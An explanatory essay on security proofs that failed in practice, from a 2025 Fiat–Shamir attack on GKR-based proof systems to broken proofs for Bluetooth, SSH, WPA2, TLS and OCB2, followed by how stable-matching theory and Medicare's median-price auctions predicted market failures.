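Many blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, are too slow to check every transaction themselves. They let outside computers process transactions in bulk, and each computer attaches a short Fiat–Shamir proof that it ran the right program correctly. In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest blockchains, was preparing to offer a reward for breaking such a proof system when it used a popular hash function called Poseidon. It asked Ron Rothblum to review the announcement. Rothblum thought the wording was too loose, since cryptographers had known for decades how to contrive protocols that fail with any hash function. He was startled to find that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of this work.

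The conversation led to a collaborative paper, *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025), which attacked a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol. GKR is named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum, Ron's brother. Green notes that the protocol's inventors had hinted that it was poorly suited to Fiat–Shamir, but had not shown that anything would go wrong.

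The GKR protocol lets a prover show that a program produces a certain output on a secret input. It represents the program as a circuit, made of layers of additions and multiplications, and the number of layers is the circuit's depth. The prover publishes the circuit C, the claimed output y\* and a commitment α to the secret input. The verifier turns the claimed output into a polynomial, picks a random point r, and checks the polynomial's value there by working back through the layers. Two different outputs give different polynomials, which agree at very few points, so a random r almost always exposes a false claim. After the transform, the point is no longer random:

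r = h(digest of C, y\*, α).

A cheating prover needs the polynomial for the real output to agree with the polynomial for the false output at r. It can arrange this by using a circuit that calculates r itself. Calculating r first and then building a circuit around it doesn't work, because changing the circuit changes its digest and therefore r.

Khovratovich and colleagues' circuit takes a secret input w and treats it as the digest of a circuit. It computes a commitment α to w and the value γ = h(w, (0, 0), α), then outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1), which can never be (0, 0). To cheat, the prover claims that the output is (0, 0) and supplies the circuit's own digest as w, so that, as in 1998, a computation receives a description of itself. This makes γ equal to r, the one point the verifier checks. The polynomial for the real output, γ − X, is zero at X = r, and the polynomial for the claimed output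 is zero everywhere. Because the two agree at r, the prover can answer every remaining question honestly.

The theorem holds for every hash function, provided mainly that the system accepts circuits deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment, plus a small constant number of layers. A second theorem shows that, for any circuit and any output someone wants to fake, there is a replacement circuit that matches the original on every input but lets the prover "prove" the fake output. Running the replacement on test inputs would therefore not expose the problem.

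Banning circuits that contain the hash function would not prevent the attack either, because an attacker can supply the attack as a program to a circuit that runs any program given to it as input. These versions of the attack need either a very deep circuit or further assumptions about the commitment method.

One system in use was Expander, made by Polyhedra. The three researchers notified the company before posting their paper in January 2025, and it quickly adopted a mitigation they had suggested, which keeps the circuits too simple to compute the hash. A month later, *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) proposed another modification based on the same restriction. Khovratovich and colleagues regard the security of such countermeasures as an open question.

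The researchers also say that some common uses seem unaffected, such as simple fixed circuits that look up values in a table or multiply a long list of numbers. Other proof systems require the prover to commit to every step of the computation, which blocks this attack. The original signature schemes concern specific problems in number theory and can't be used to prove statements about arbitrary programs. However, the researchers warn that there may be attacks on these protocols that nobody has found yet.

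In August 2026, Fenzi's *How to prove more false statements* extended the attack to another group of proof systems, in which someone writes a program and software converts it into the equations to be proved. Variants of two known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable if the conversion step is powerful enough and the prover controls the program. A cheating prover can then prepare a convincing transcript before the exact statement is fixed. Fenzi also proved that calculating the first challenge from the finished equations, instead of from the program, makes the system as sound as the underlying protocol is without the conversion step. This is a firmer result than the earlier countermeasures had, but the underlying protocol's own security still has to be established.

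### How much it matters in practice

Experts disagree about whether the attack could be used for theft. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier called the result exciting in theory but did not expect practical attacks, because it only extended a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" situations. He accepted that it rules out a general security proof for Fiat–Shamir. But Yogev told Quanta that the attack "could be easily used to actually steal money". Canetti also thought it serious, because programmers often modify code to run on different systems, and an attacker might hide the malicious part in a complicated program.

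How serious the attack is depends largely on who writes the program and how carefully others read it. In Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, Green pointed out that a proof system shows only that someone ran a given program, so users already have to check the program for back doors. In the best case, the attack adds one more kind of back door to look for. In the worst case Green could imagine, a malicious program could undermine honest ones, because some systems combine thousands of proofs by proving that each was checked, and a flaw in one might spread to the rest. Green doubted this could happen but had no proof to rule it out.

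Justin Thaler, a researcher quoted by Quanta, was more worried in the short term about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir software, and thought people were unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious part because a version without it would probably run faster. That argument is reassuring when users choose the program on its merits, but less so for the systems Fenzi studied, where Fenzi says the program often comes from an adversary.

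### What the 1998 theorem anticipated

The theorem came 27 years before the attack and supplied its mechanism, and at least one system in use had the flaw. The case therefore counts as an anticipated failure, but only for proof systems that accept statements about programs able to compute the system's own hash function. Canetti and his co-authors did not predict that anyone would build such systems. Green came closer about five years before the attack, when he warned that counterexamples like those from 1998 might arise by accident in real protocols that can prove statements about arbitrary programs.

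Halevi raised the possibility that attacks on real schemes would eventually appear, but so far this has not happened for ordinary signatures and encryption. The random-oracle proof for the GKR-based system gave false assurance to anyone who thought it covered the version with a real hash function.

The Byzantine generals paper anticipated a failure that arose independently of the theory, when the Shuttle's diode cracked. Khovratovich and colleagues, by contrast, started from the theorem's 1998 construction and looked for a standard protocol on which it would work. Their attack proves that the flaw existed, but it doesn't show how often a programmer would create an exploitable circuit by accident.

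## Proved cryptographic protocols that were later broken

Khovratovich and his co-authors had to build a special circuit to defeat a security proof, but other proved protocols failed in phones, wireless networks and server software, usually for more ordinary reasons. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) collects dozens of cases in which a protocol was less secure than its proof suggested. It divides a security proof into four components: a description of the protocol, a definition of what the attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and the proof itself. A fault in any of these can leave users exposed.

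Koblitz and Menezes dislike the term "provable security" because outsiders take it to mean certainty. They accept that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out some kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. They object to stronger claims, such as Victor Shoup's statement about two decades earlier that a proof excludes even shortcuts "we have not yet even imagined". They reply that history has proved Shoup wrong "again and again".

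### Half of a Bluetooth key

When a phone and a car pair over Bluetooth, they have to agree on a secret key while an attacker may be altering their messages. In the mode called Numeric Comparison, each device sends the other a public key, which is a point (x, y) on an agreed elliptic curve

y² = x³ + ax + b.

Each device multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number. Both get the same point, and its x-coordinate becomes the shared key. The devices then display six-digit numbers computed from the public keys and random values, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. The designers intended an attacker who tampered with the exchange to have a one-in-a-million chance of success.

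In *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (2009), Lindell gave what he called a rigorous proof that Bluetooth's numeric comparison mode is secure. The proof did not need a random oracle. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann's *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* described an attack that worked on most Bluetooth devices then available.

The attacker changes the y-coordinate of both public keys to zero in transit. The six-digit numbers still match because they depend only on the x-coordinates. The altered points are no longer on the agreed curve, but the formulas for adding points don't use the curve parameter b, so a device that doesn't check the points continues the calculation. Multiplying a point of the form (x, 0) by any even number gives the group's zero element. If both secret numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time, both devices end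 up with a key of zero, which the attacker knows. An attacker who also intercepts later messages can raise the success rate to 50%. In the remaining cases the pairing fails.

Koblitz and Menezes trace the problem to a simplification in Lindell's description of the protocol. Lindell treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates, so in his version the devices computed the six digits from the whole public keys. The real protocol used only half of each key. The attack would almost certainly have made the displays disagree in Lindell's version, and the owner would have noticed.

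The proof is therefore correct for a protocol that Bluetooth devices did not run. It gave false assurance about the real one, though a device built exactly as Lindell described would have been safe from this attack. Biham and Neumann agree that authenticating both coordinates would have stopped it. Checking that each point lies on the curve would also have stopped it, and the Bluetooth standard listed this check as one of three optional defences. These defences were added after a 2008 patent showed how an attacker could use points from the wrong curve to extract a device's secret number. Most manufacturers chose another of the three, changing their keys regularly, which does not prevent the later attack. Biham and Neumann tested the attack with a modified USB adapter that altered the coordinates itself. This showed that the devices would accept bad points, but they did not intercept a pairing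 over the air.

A proof can also lead a designer to remove a safeguard. Hugo Krawczyk designed a faster variant of the key-agreement protocol MQV and left out a check on public keys because the security proof seemed to work without it. MQV's designers had included the check to prevent a known attack. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the proof had flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to the same attack.

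A security proof that accurately models one part of a system may still miss attacks that involve other parts. Fischlin and Sanina point out in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* that earlier analyses, including Lindell's, often examined a single pairing mode. The later Method Confusion attack mixes two modes by getting one device to use Numeric Comparison while the other expects the owner to type in a number.

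### SSH packets that arrive in pieces

The SSH login protocol had the predictable starting values that Wei Dai warned about in 2002. That year Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre proposed several variants of SSH's packet encryption that avoided this weakness, and proved them secure. One kept CBC, the block-chaining method, but gave each packet a random starting value. Another used counter mode, which encrypts a series of counter values and combines the results with the text.

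In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered plaintext from OpenSSH, the leading SSH implementation. Each SSH packet begins with an encrypted length field, which the receiver has to decrypt to find out how much data to wait for. Each packet also carries a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag, computed with a secret key, that lets the receiver detect changes. The receiver can check the MAC only after the whole packet has arrived.

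The attacker copies an encrypted block Cᵢ from earlier traffic and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts the block and reads its first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends junk a little at a time until the receiver reports a bad tag, and the amount of junk reveals the length. If D is the decryption function and Cₙ is the last block before the new packet, the receiver has computed

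D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cₙ,

while the original text was

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁.

The attacker can see Cₙ and Cᵢ₋₁ on the network, so learning 32 bits of the first value is enough to compute 32 bits of the second. OpenSSH rejected implausible lengths, which cut the chance of success per attempt to 2⁻¹⁸, or about one in 262,000.

Paterson and Watson (2010) explain in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* that the security definition used in 2002 treated each ciphertext as a single unit whose end the receiver could recognize in advance. Real SSH traffic arrives over the network in fragments. The attack worked against both ordinary SSH and the CBC variant that Bellare and his co-authors had proved secure, so the proof gave false assurance even to someone who had followed it exactly. Joux, Martinet and Valette's 2002 warning concerned piecemeal encryption, whereas the SSH attack exploited piecemeal decryption.

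OpenSSH's developers at first had few details of the attack and thought it looked much like the weakness described in 2002. A British government advisory recommended counter mode, which had a published SSH standard and was covered by one of the 2002 proofs. That proof did not cover fragments, so Paterson and Watson built a model that included both fragments and the length field, and proved counter mode secure in it.

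Defenders of provable security can cite this as evidence that their method works, since theorists learned from the attack what the model lacked and added it. The repair took about a year and covered the mode that administrators were being told to adopt. But many servers continued to run vulnerable software after the model was repaired. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, scanned the internet in late 2015 and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still open to the original attack, plus 886,449 servers running a smaller program called Dropbear that were open to a variant. They also found that OpenSSH's patch for CBC left a timing difference that allowed a related attack.

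The same paper corrected and extended an existing model, then proved several newer SSH encryption modes secure against fragmented delivery. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2024) later showed that one of them, ChaCha20-Poly1305, was vulnerable to an attack on the connection as a whole. SSH does not restart its message numbering when encryption begins, so an attacker can insert extra messages before that point and delete the same number of encrypted messages afterwards without causing a mismatch in the numbering.

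### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, uses a four-message handshake to give a laptop and an access point a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford University published a proof that the handshake kept the key secret and confirmed who held it. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published a key reinstallation attack (KRACK) against the handshake.

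The laptop starts using the key when it receives the third message, and it sends the fourth as an acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement goes missing, the access point sends the third message again. Many devices then reinstalled the same key and reset their packet counter to its starting value. An attacker who blocked the acknowledgement could therefore make the laptop encrypt new packets with the same key and counter values as old ones. Comparing the old and new packets can expose their contents.

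In KRACK, the attacker never learns the key, and both properties proved about the handshake in 2005 remained true. Vanhoef and Piessens noted that the proof did not model when a device installs its key. But someone choosing a wireless network wants to know whether outsiders can read the traffic, and could easily mistake a proof that the handshake is secure for an answer.

### Authenticate first or encrypt first

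In 2000 Bellare and Namprempre compared the orders in which a protocol can apply encryption and a MAC. They showed that encrypting first and then computing the tag from the ciphertext is safe with any sound cipher and any MAC that meets a suitably strong definition. Computing the tag from the plaintext and then encrypting both, as SSL and TLS did, has no such general guarantee.

Krawczyk demonstrated the danger in 2001 with a contrived cipher. It replaces each 0 in the message with 00 and each 1 with either 01 or 10, chosen at random, and then XORs the result with a random string. An attacker flips both bits of one encrypted pair. If the original bit was 1, the flip turns 01 into 10 or the reverse, so the receiver still reads a 1 and the tag is valid. If the original bit was 0, the flip turns 00 into 11 and the receiver rejects the message. The receiver's reaction therefore reveals the bit,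 even though the cipher hides everything from an eavesdropper and the MAC is sound.

Krawczyk also proved that the TLS order is secure when encryption uses CBC mode, and wrote in the paper's abstract that current implementations using that mode "are safe". According to Koblitz and Menezes, the proof simplified TLS in two ways. It assumed a new random starting value for each packet, but TLS 1.0 used predictable values, which the BEAST attack later exploited. It also left out padding, which fills out a message to a whole number of blocks.

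TLS added the padding after computing the authentication tag, so the tag did not protect the padding. A receiver had to decrypt a packet and examine its padding before it could check the packet for tampering. This could reveal to attackers whether the padding was valid. Serge Vaudenay described this leak in 2002, and he and others used it against TLS the next year. Krawczyk's contrived example had the same kind of leak, so the general warning was right about the mechanism, and the proof that exempted TLS gave false assurance.

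Koblitz and Menezes see what followed as a cycle of proofs and attacks. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton proved the encryption in TLS 1.1 secure in a model that included padding, but warned that the result might not apply if attackers could tell one kind of decryption failure from another. Two years later, the Lucky 13 attack relied on telling them apart. AlFardan and Paterson wrote that their attacks did not contradict the 2011 theorem but "relativize" its applicability to practice. Koblitz and Menezes read this as an admission that the theorem does not apply to practice.

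That seems a little unfair to the 2011 paper, which had named the condition that failed. An engineer who read the warning would have known what to test. Koblitz and Menezes are more convincing when they doubt that any model can cover every physical leak. Models of "leakage resilience" typically assume a limit on how many secret bits escape, such as half of a key. Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could establish that a real device stays within that limit.

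The theorists' general advice, to encrypt first and then compute the tag over the ciphertext, held up better than the proofs for particular versions of TLS. This order lets the receiver reject an altered packet before looking at its padding. Engineers standardized it as an option for TLS in 2014, and TLS 1.3 dropped CBC in 2018.

### Problems that were easier than expected

A proof also loses its value if the problem it assumes to be hard turns out to be easy. Researchers have studied the best-known problems, such as factoring, for decades, but Koblitz and Menezes complain that designers increasingly rely on newer ones that almost nobody has tried to solve. The security of one public-key scheme relied on the difficulty of finding the roots of specially chosen quadratic equations. Its designers expected an attack on their recommended settings to take at least 2⁸⁰ steps, but other researchers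 recovered the private keys in 5 and 30 minutes.

A proof can at least show attackers and defenders where a protocol might fail. In 2001 Claus Schnorr pointed out that a blind signature scheme, which lets someone sign a message without seeing it, would be insecure against attackers who ran many signing sessions at once if ROS, a problem about systems of equations, was easy to solve. He did not establish whether it was. In 2021 Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues found a fast method for solving ROS with enough simultaneous sessions, which broke the scheme in that setting.

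### Two mistakes in proofs

OAEP, the RSA encryption format that Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994, had a faulty proof for seven years before Shoup noticed. It scrambles a message m with a random string r, using two hash functions G and H:

s = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

The sender then encrypts s and t together with RSA or another function that only the holder of the private key can reverse. The security argument covered only the lunchtime attacker, who loses access to the decryption device before seeing the challenge, but cryptographers widely believed the scheme was also secure against the stronger Rackoff–Simon attacker.

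To show that the gap mattered, Shoup imagined an encryption function that leaves s readable and lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden t. An attacker could then change the message part of s, calculate how H(s) changes, and adjust t so that r stays the same. The result is a valid encryption of a related message, so the device will decrypt it. This meant that no proof could cover every encryption function, although people had thought the original proof did.

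RSA does not have the properties that Shoup's attack needs. In the same year, Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues proved OAEP secure with RSA specifically, still using random oracles and with a weaker numerical guarantee. Nobody had broken the scheme through the gap in the original proof. James Manger found an attack on some OAEP implementations in 2001, but it relied on error messages and timing, which neither proof modelled.

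Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 as a fast way to encrypt and authenticate a message together, and an international standard included it in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018), Inoue and Minematsu showed that an attacker could forge messages after seeing a single encryption of mostly known text. They had been rereading the security proof for educational purposes and found a small flaw, which they first tried to repair because they believed the design was sound.

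OCB2 hides the inputs to its block cipher with masks made from a secret value that changes with every message. It applies a mask both before and after the cipher for every block except the last, which gets a mask only before. *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* (Minematsu, 2018) traces the error in OCB2's security proof to a step that joins two results. The first result holds only if an attacker can never get the same mask used both ways, with and without masking after the cipher, and OCB2 allowed this.

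Suppose a sender encrypts a two-block message whose first block happens to be ℓ, the code that OCB2 uses for the length of a full block. The ciphertext is

C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 2L)

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 4L),

where the multiplications follow the rules of a finite field in which 2L ⊕ 6L = 4L. The attacker now submits a one-block ciphertext, C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂. The receiver treats this as a last block and removes E(ℓ ⊕ 2L), which leaves the message ℓ ⊕ 2L. The correct tag for that message is

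E(ℓ ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L) = E(ℓ ⊕ 4L) = M₂ ⊕ C₂,

which is the tag the attacker sent. The forgery always succeeds, however strong the cipher E is.

Within three weeks, other researchers had extended the attack to recover the text of encrypted messages. In January 2019 the responsible standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that OCB2 "should no longer be used". Using both masks on the last block would have prevented the attacks, and the versions before and after OCB2 were not vulnerable. But Liénardy and Lafitte (2023) reported a smaller flaw in the proof for OCB3. The flaw matters when the number that identifies each message is unusually short.

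Koblitz and Menezes list ten faulty proofs for protocols of practical importance, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences. They blame tight deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read. Mridul Nandi and colleagues found mistakes in a series of published proofs. Some of the proofs needed only a correction, but two of the schemes were completely insecure. Minematsu concluded from OCB2 that active checking by outsiders matters even more than the quality of the original proof.

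### Whether unproved designs do worse

Defenders of security proofs can accept these cases and still argue that designs without proofs fail more often. Lindell gave this as a reason for analysing Bluetooth, noting that people had often found weaknesses in unproved key-exchange protocols, sometimes many years after release.

Pomcor's *Has Bluetooth Become Secure* (2015) reports that Lindell also examined Bluetooth's Passkey Entry mode, in which the owner types in a number, and found two easy attacks on devices that reuse the same number. An eavesdropper on one pairing could learn the number in less than a second. Lindell published these attacks in 2008, while Numeric Comparison, the mode he proved secure, lasted until 2018. The 2018 attack broke both modes through a flaw they shared, which the proof did not protect against.

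The evidence from SSH points partly the other way. Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, writes in *Terrapin Attack and Strict KEX* that, as far as he knows, nobody had proved the protocol secure before it became a standard, and that it has still done "pretty well", except for its CBC modes. The 2002 proofs do not settle the question, because counter mode resisted the 2009 attack but one of the proved CBC variants did not.

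Proofs plausibly reduce failures, but these comparisons involve only a few designs, and the proved ones may also have had more careful authors and reviewers. Koblitz and Menezes do not say how many proved schemes remain unbroken, and the defenders they quote give no failure rate for unproved schemes.

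## Stable matching and equilibrium bidding as predictions of market failure

In the 1960s and 1970s, regions of Britain's National Health Service adopted different procedures for assigning new doctors to their first hospital posts. This gave economists something closer to a comparison of proved and unproved designs doing the same job in similar conditions, which cryptographers seldom get. Some procedures collapsed within a few years, while others were still running two decades later. The economist Alvin Roth used the British schemes to test an explanation he had proposed for the success of a similar American system.

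### Doctors who would rather be elsewhere

Suppose two new doctors, Adams and Baker, both prefer City Hospital to County Hospital, and both hospitals prefer Adams to Baker. A clearinghouse sends Adams to County and Baker to City. This matching is unstable because Adams and City prefer each other to their assigned matches, and they can find this out with one phone call.

In a stable matching, no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to the partners they got, and nobody has a partner they find unacceptable. Swapping Adams and Baker makes the example stable. Baker still prefers City, but City prefers Adams.

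David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure in 1962 that always finds a stable matching in a simple market like this one. Each hospital makes offers to its favourite doctors. Each doctor holds on to the best offer so far and rejects the rest, and rejected hospitals make offers to the next doctors on their lists. The offers become final when the rejections stop. If a hospital prefers a doctor it didn't get to one it did, it must already have made that doctor an offer, and the doctor must have turned it down for a better one.

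American hospitals had reached a similar procedure by trial and error. They competed for students by hiring earlier and earlier, and by 1944 were filling posts two years in advance. Medical schools then imposed a common date, which moved the competition to the last few hours. A student with an offer from a third-choice hospital would wait to hear from the second choice, while the third pressed for an answer. By 1949 the participants considered even a 12-hour deadline too long. In 1952 they started a voluntary clearinghouse. About 95% of graduates used it until the mid-1970s, when married couples looking for two jobs in the same place began to leave.

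Roth showed in 1984 that the 1952 procedure produces stable matchings, although nobody knew this when the hospitals adopted it. But its method for placing couples often produced unstable ones. Roth hypothesized that instability had caused the earlier chaos, that stability explained the clearinghouse's success, and that couples left because they could find better positions outside it. He proposed this explanation after the fact, and there were others, including that any central clearinghouse might have ended the chaos.

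### Seven British schemes

In the British schemes, students and consultants (senior doctors) ranked each other, and a computer assigned the posts. In *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, Roth (1991) compared the seven schemes, out of more than a dozen, whose rules he could establish precisely.

| Scheme | Method | Stable? | Outcome by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 1966 | Priority | Not always | Abandoned for good around 1981, after two earlier failures |
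| Newcastle, 1967 | Priority | Not always | Abandoned in 1981 |
| Edinburgh, 1967 | Priority | Not always | Replaced around 1969 |
| Edinburgh, about 1969 | Gale–Shapley | Yes, with rare exceptions | In use |
| Cardiff, about 1971 | Gale–Shapley | Yes, with rare exceptions | In use |
| London Hospital, 1973 | Highest total score | Not always | In use |
| Cambridge, 1978 | Highest total score | Not always | In use |

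Birmingham and Newcastle multiplied the rankings that each consultant and student gave each other, and filled posts in order from the lowest product. A consultant and a student who ranked each other third had a product of 9. Another student who ranked that consultant first, and whom the consultant ranked sixth, had a product of only 6, so the computer made that match sooner. In an example Roth constructed, a consultant and a student who are each other's third choice both end up with their sixth.

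Those two could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand to rank each other first, which guaranteed the match. Each such deal removed a post and a candidate from the pool, which left honest participants worse off and gave them more reason to make deals themselves. Newcastle's postgraduate dean, John Anderson, told Roth that shortly before the scheme ended, up to 80% of participants were listing only a first choice. His account supports the proposed mechanism as well as the outcome. The Birmingham accounts also describe consultants promising jobs in advance.

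The London and Cambridge schemes survived without guaranteeing stability, but they served the two smallest markets, each made up of graduates of a single medical school. An official at the London Hospital wrote that refusing an assigned post "would be considered pretty bad form". Private deals were also less reliable there, because a scheme that maximized the total score might separate two people who ranked each other first. Roth concluded that instability is dangerous mainly when participants can find and act on it.

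This claim is narrower than the original hypothesis, and the two schemes that survived, in Edinburgh and Cardiff, helped to shape it. British students needed two posts, one in medicine and one in surgery, so even a stable matching could leave a larger group of students and consultants who would all gain by rearranging their jobs. Such a group is much harder to organize than one student and one consultant, who need only a phone call. A stricter theory that required schemes to rule out these groups would have wrongly predicted failure in Edinburgh and Cardiff.

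Roth had based his hypothesis that unstable clearinghouses would collapse on American evidence, so the British schemes were a fair test of it. But they do not count as anticipated failures, because all three abandoned schemes had collapsed before he published the hypothesis in 1984. Gale and Shapley had defined stability before any of the schemes began, but they had not made this prediction.

### The same market with only the rule changed

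Newcastle and Edinburgh differed in more than their algorithms, so the pattern could have been a coincidence. Kagel and Roth (2000) removed the other differences by running small markets in a laboratory, as reported in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*. Six subjects played firms and six played workers. A match with a desirable partner paid about $15 and one with a less desirable partner about $5. Matching early cost $1 or $2, but a firm could make only one offer per period, so those who waited risked missing out.

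After the subjects had got used to matching early, the experimenters added a clearinghouse for anyone still unmatched in the final period. Some groups used Newcastle's priority rule and others used a stable one, and both were given the same information about how the clearinghouse worked. Early matching persisted under the priority rule and gradually declined under the stable rule.

Neither clearinghouse had much immediate effect. Some people tried to match early, failed, and so used the clearinghouse. Under the stable rule they learned that waiting was safe, while under the priority rule they learned to try harder to match early next time. Researchers could not have learned this from British records, partly because people hide deals that break the rules.

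The experiment reproduced the British pattern when a bad match cost much more than matching early. Kagel and Roth cite earlier theoretical work showing that instability is neither necessary nor sufficient for early hiring, because the cost of matching early also matters.

### Stable schemes that failed anyway

Stability has not always been enough to keep a clearinghouse going. Vancouver law firms left a stable scheme for trainee lawyers in 1995, and the dental specialty of periodontics left another in 1997, though other Canadian provinces and dental specialties kept theirs. The best-studied collapse was in American gastroenterology, which had used a stable match for training posts since 1986. In 1996, as the specialty was cutting posts and lengthening the training, the number of applicants fell even faster than the number of posts. Programmes that feared they would not fill their posts began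 making early offers, and the match ended within a few years. Nicholas McKinney, Muriel Niederle and Roth argued in 2005 that it took an unusual shock of this kind to destroy a stable clearinghouse. The specialty restored the match in 2006.

Couples pose a different problem because a market that includes them may have no stable matching. Suppose two hospitals have one post each. A couple will accept jobs only if the woman gets the post at the first hospital and the man gets the post at the second. A single doctor would take either post but prefers the first. The first hospital prefers the woman to the single doctor, and the second prefers the single doctor to the man.

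- If the couple get both jobs, the second hospital and the single doctor would rather have each other.
- If the single doctor takes the second job, the couple drop out, and the single doctor moves to the vacancy at the first hospital.
- If the single doctor is at the first hospital, the second has a vacancy, so the couple can return and take both jobs.

Roth proved in 1984 that when couples take part in a match, there can be no stable matching, which means every possible assignment gives somebody a reason to leave. But when he and Elliott Peranson redesigned the American medical match in the 1990s, they found a stable matching for every past year's lists they tried, couples included, and published the results in 1999. Later theory suggests that this is because the chance of having no stable matching becomes very small when couples are few compared with the size of the market. The couples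 who left the match in the 1970s had a real grievance, but it came from how the clearinghouse handled them, and the impossibility theorem has so far been close to a false alarm for this market.

### Paying the median bid

Roth's theory was mostly tested on schemes that had already failed. Economists published their analysis of Medicare's auctions, however, before most of the auction programme existed. Medicare, the American public insurer for older and disabled people, had been buying wheelchairs, oxygen equipment and similar items at prices based largely on charges from the late 1980s. In November 2009 it held auctions in nine metropolitan areas to set new prices.

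Medicare accepted the lowest bids until the winners had enough capacity to meet expected demand. It then offered every winner the median of the winning bids, and winners could turn down the contract after seeing the price. Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman (2015), in *Designed to Fail*, write that no earlier auction had used median pricing. Withdrawable bids were rare and had caused embarrassing defaults when Australia sold satellite-television licences in 1993.

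A standard alternative pays all winners the lowest losing bid and makes their bids binding. If each supplier has one unit to sell, its best strategy is to bid its true cost, whatever the others do, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid.

This example is modelled on theirs. Medicare wants three wheelchairs, and five suppliers have one each. Their costs are $100 for A, $200 for B, $300 for C, $400 for D and $500 for E. The minimum bid is $50, and a supplier will sell if the price covers its cost.

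| Pricing rule | Bids | Winners | Price | Wheelchairs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest losing bid | Everyone bids cost | A, B, C | $400 | 3 |
| Median winning bid | Everyone bids cost | A, B, C | $200 | 2 |
| Median winning bid | D bids $50, the rest bid cost | D, A, B | $100 | 1 |
| Median winning bid | Everyone bids $50 | Any three | $50 | 0 |

With honest bids, the median price is too low for C, who withdraws. Medicare then offers C's contract to D at the same price, and D also declines. If D bids $50 instead, D is sure to win and lowers the price to $100. D then declines the contract without penalty. If the price had been above $400, D could have sold at a profit. A low bid is therefore a free option to sell at whatever price the auction produces, and it lets D wait until the price is known to calculate its costs.

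D has other sensible choices besides the minimum bid. Merlob, Plott and Zhang (2011), in *The CMS Auction*, point out that a supplier can do at least as well by bidding above its cost. But nothing discourages low bids, and the last row of the table is an equilibrium, meaning no participant gains by changing strategy alone. A supplier who raised its bid would lose to the other four, and the price would still be $50.

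Making bids binding would not have fixed the median rule. Winners could then be forced to sell at a loss, so suppliers would bid above cost. For three winners and four bidders, Cramton and colleagues found an equilibrium in which higher-cost suppliers always bid more, but it left about an 11% chance that the price would fail to cover some winner's cost. For seven winners and twelve bidders, their calculations indicated that no such equilibrium existed, so high-cost suppliers could displace cheaper ones.

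Their model was much simpler than the real auction. In the model, each supplier sells one unit of one product, whereas real suppliers bid on whole categories of equipment, and Medicare ranked them by a weighted average of their bids. Cramton and his co-authors thought it unlikely that the median rule would work better in a more complicated setting. Katzman and Kerry Anne McGeary had found in a 2008 analysis that the weighted average gave suppliers a strong reason to distort their individual bids.

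### From the laboratory to patients

Merlob and his co-authors ran the auction with students at Caltech and the University of Maryland in October and November 2010. Each auction had 12 or 16 sellers, of whom seven could win, and the experimenters assigned each seller a cost at random. When the price was the lowest losing bid and bids were binding, the buyer got all seven units every time, at close to the competitive price.

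Under Medicare's rules, the buyer got all seven units in only 3 of 138 rounds and got none in about a fifth. About one bid in five was at or near the minimum, and among the Caltech groups this share rose from 12% to 26% as bidders gained experience. Average prices ranged from about a third to 70% of the competitive level.

The experimenters also tested Medicare's two unusual rules separately. With median pricing and binding bids, the buyer got every unit, but the price averaged 89% of the competitive level and some sellers lost money. With withdrawable bids and the standard pricing rule, the buyer got an average of 5.8 of the seven units. The combination was much worse than either rule alone. Charging a fee to bid eliminated the very low bids, which suggests that the students had bid low because it was free, not to hurt their rivals.

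Medicare introduced its new prices in nine areas in January 2011 and in 91 more in July 2013. *Can Competitive Bidding Work in Health Care?* (Ji, 2021) compared these 100 areas with others where Medicare kept its old price list. Prices fell by 45%, and the share of patients using the equipment fell by about 11%. Patients leaving hospital were 7.8% less likely to receive equipment within a week, but only 4.2% less likely within 30 days, which suggests that some got it late.

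If the old prices were too high, suppliers should have been able to accept a cut and still meet demand. A fall in both price and quantity suggests that the cut went too far. Ji obtained the suppliers' bids through a freedom-of-information request, used a bidding model to infer their costs, and estimated that prices were on average 6% below the level at which supply would have met demand. This estimate is less certain than the measured falls in price and use, because it assumes that all suppliers in an auction followed the same equilibrium and that those with higher costs bid more. Cramton and his co-authors had questioned whether bidders would behave so regularly.

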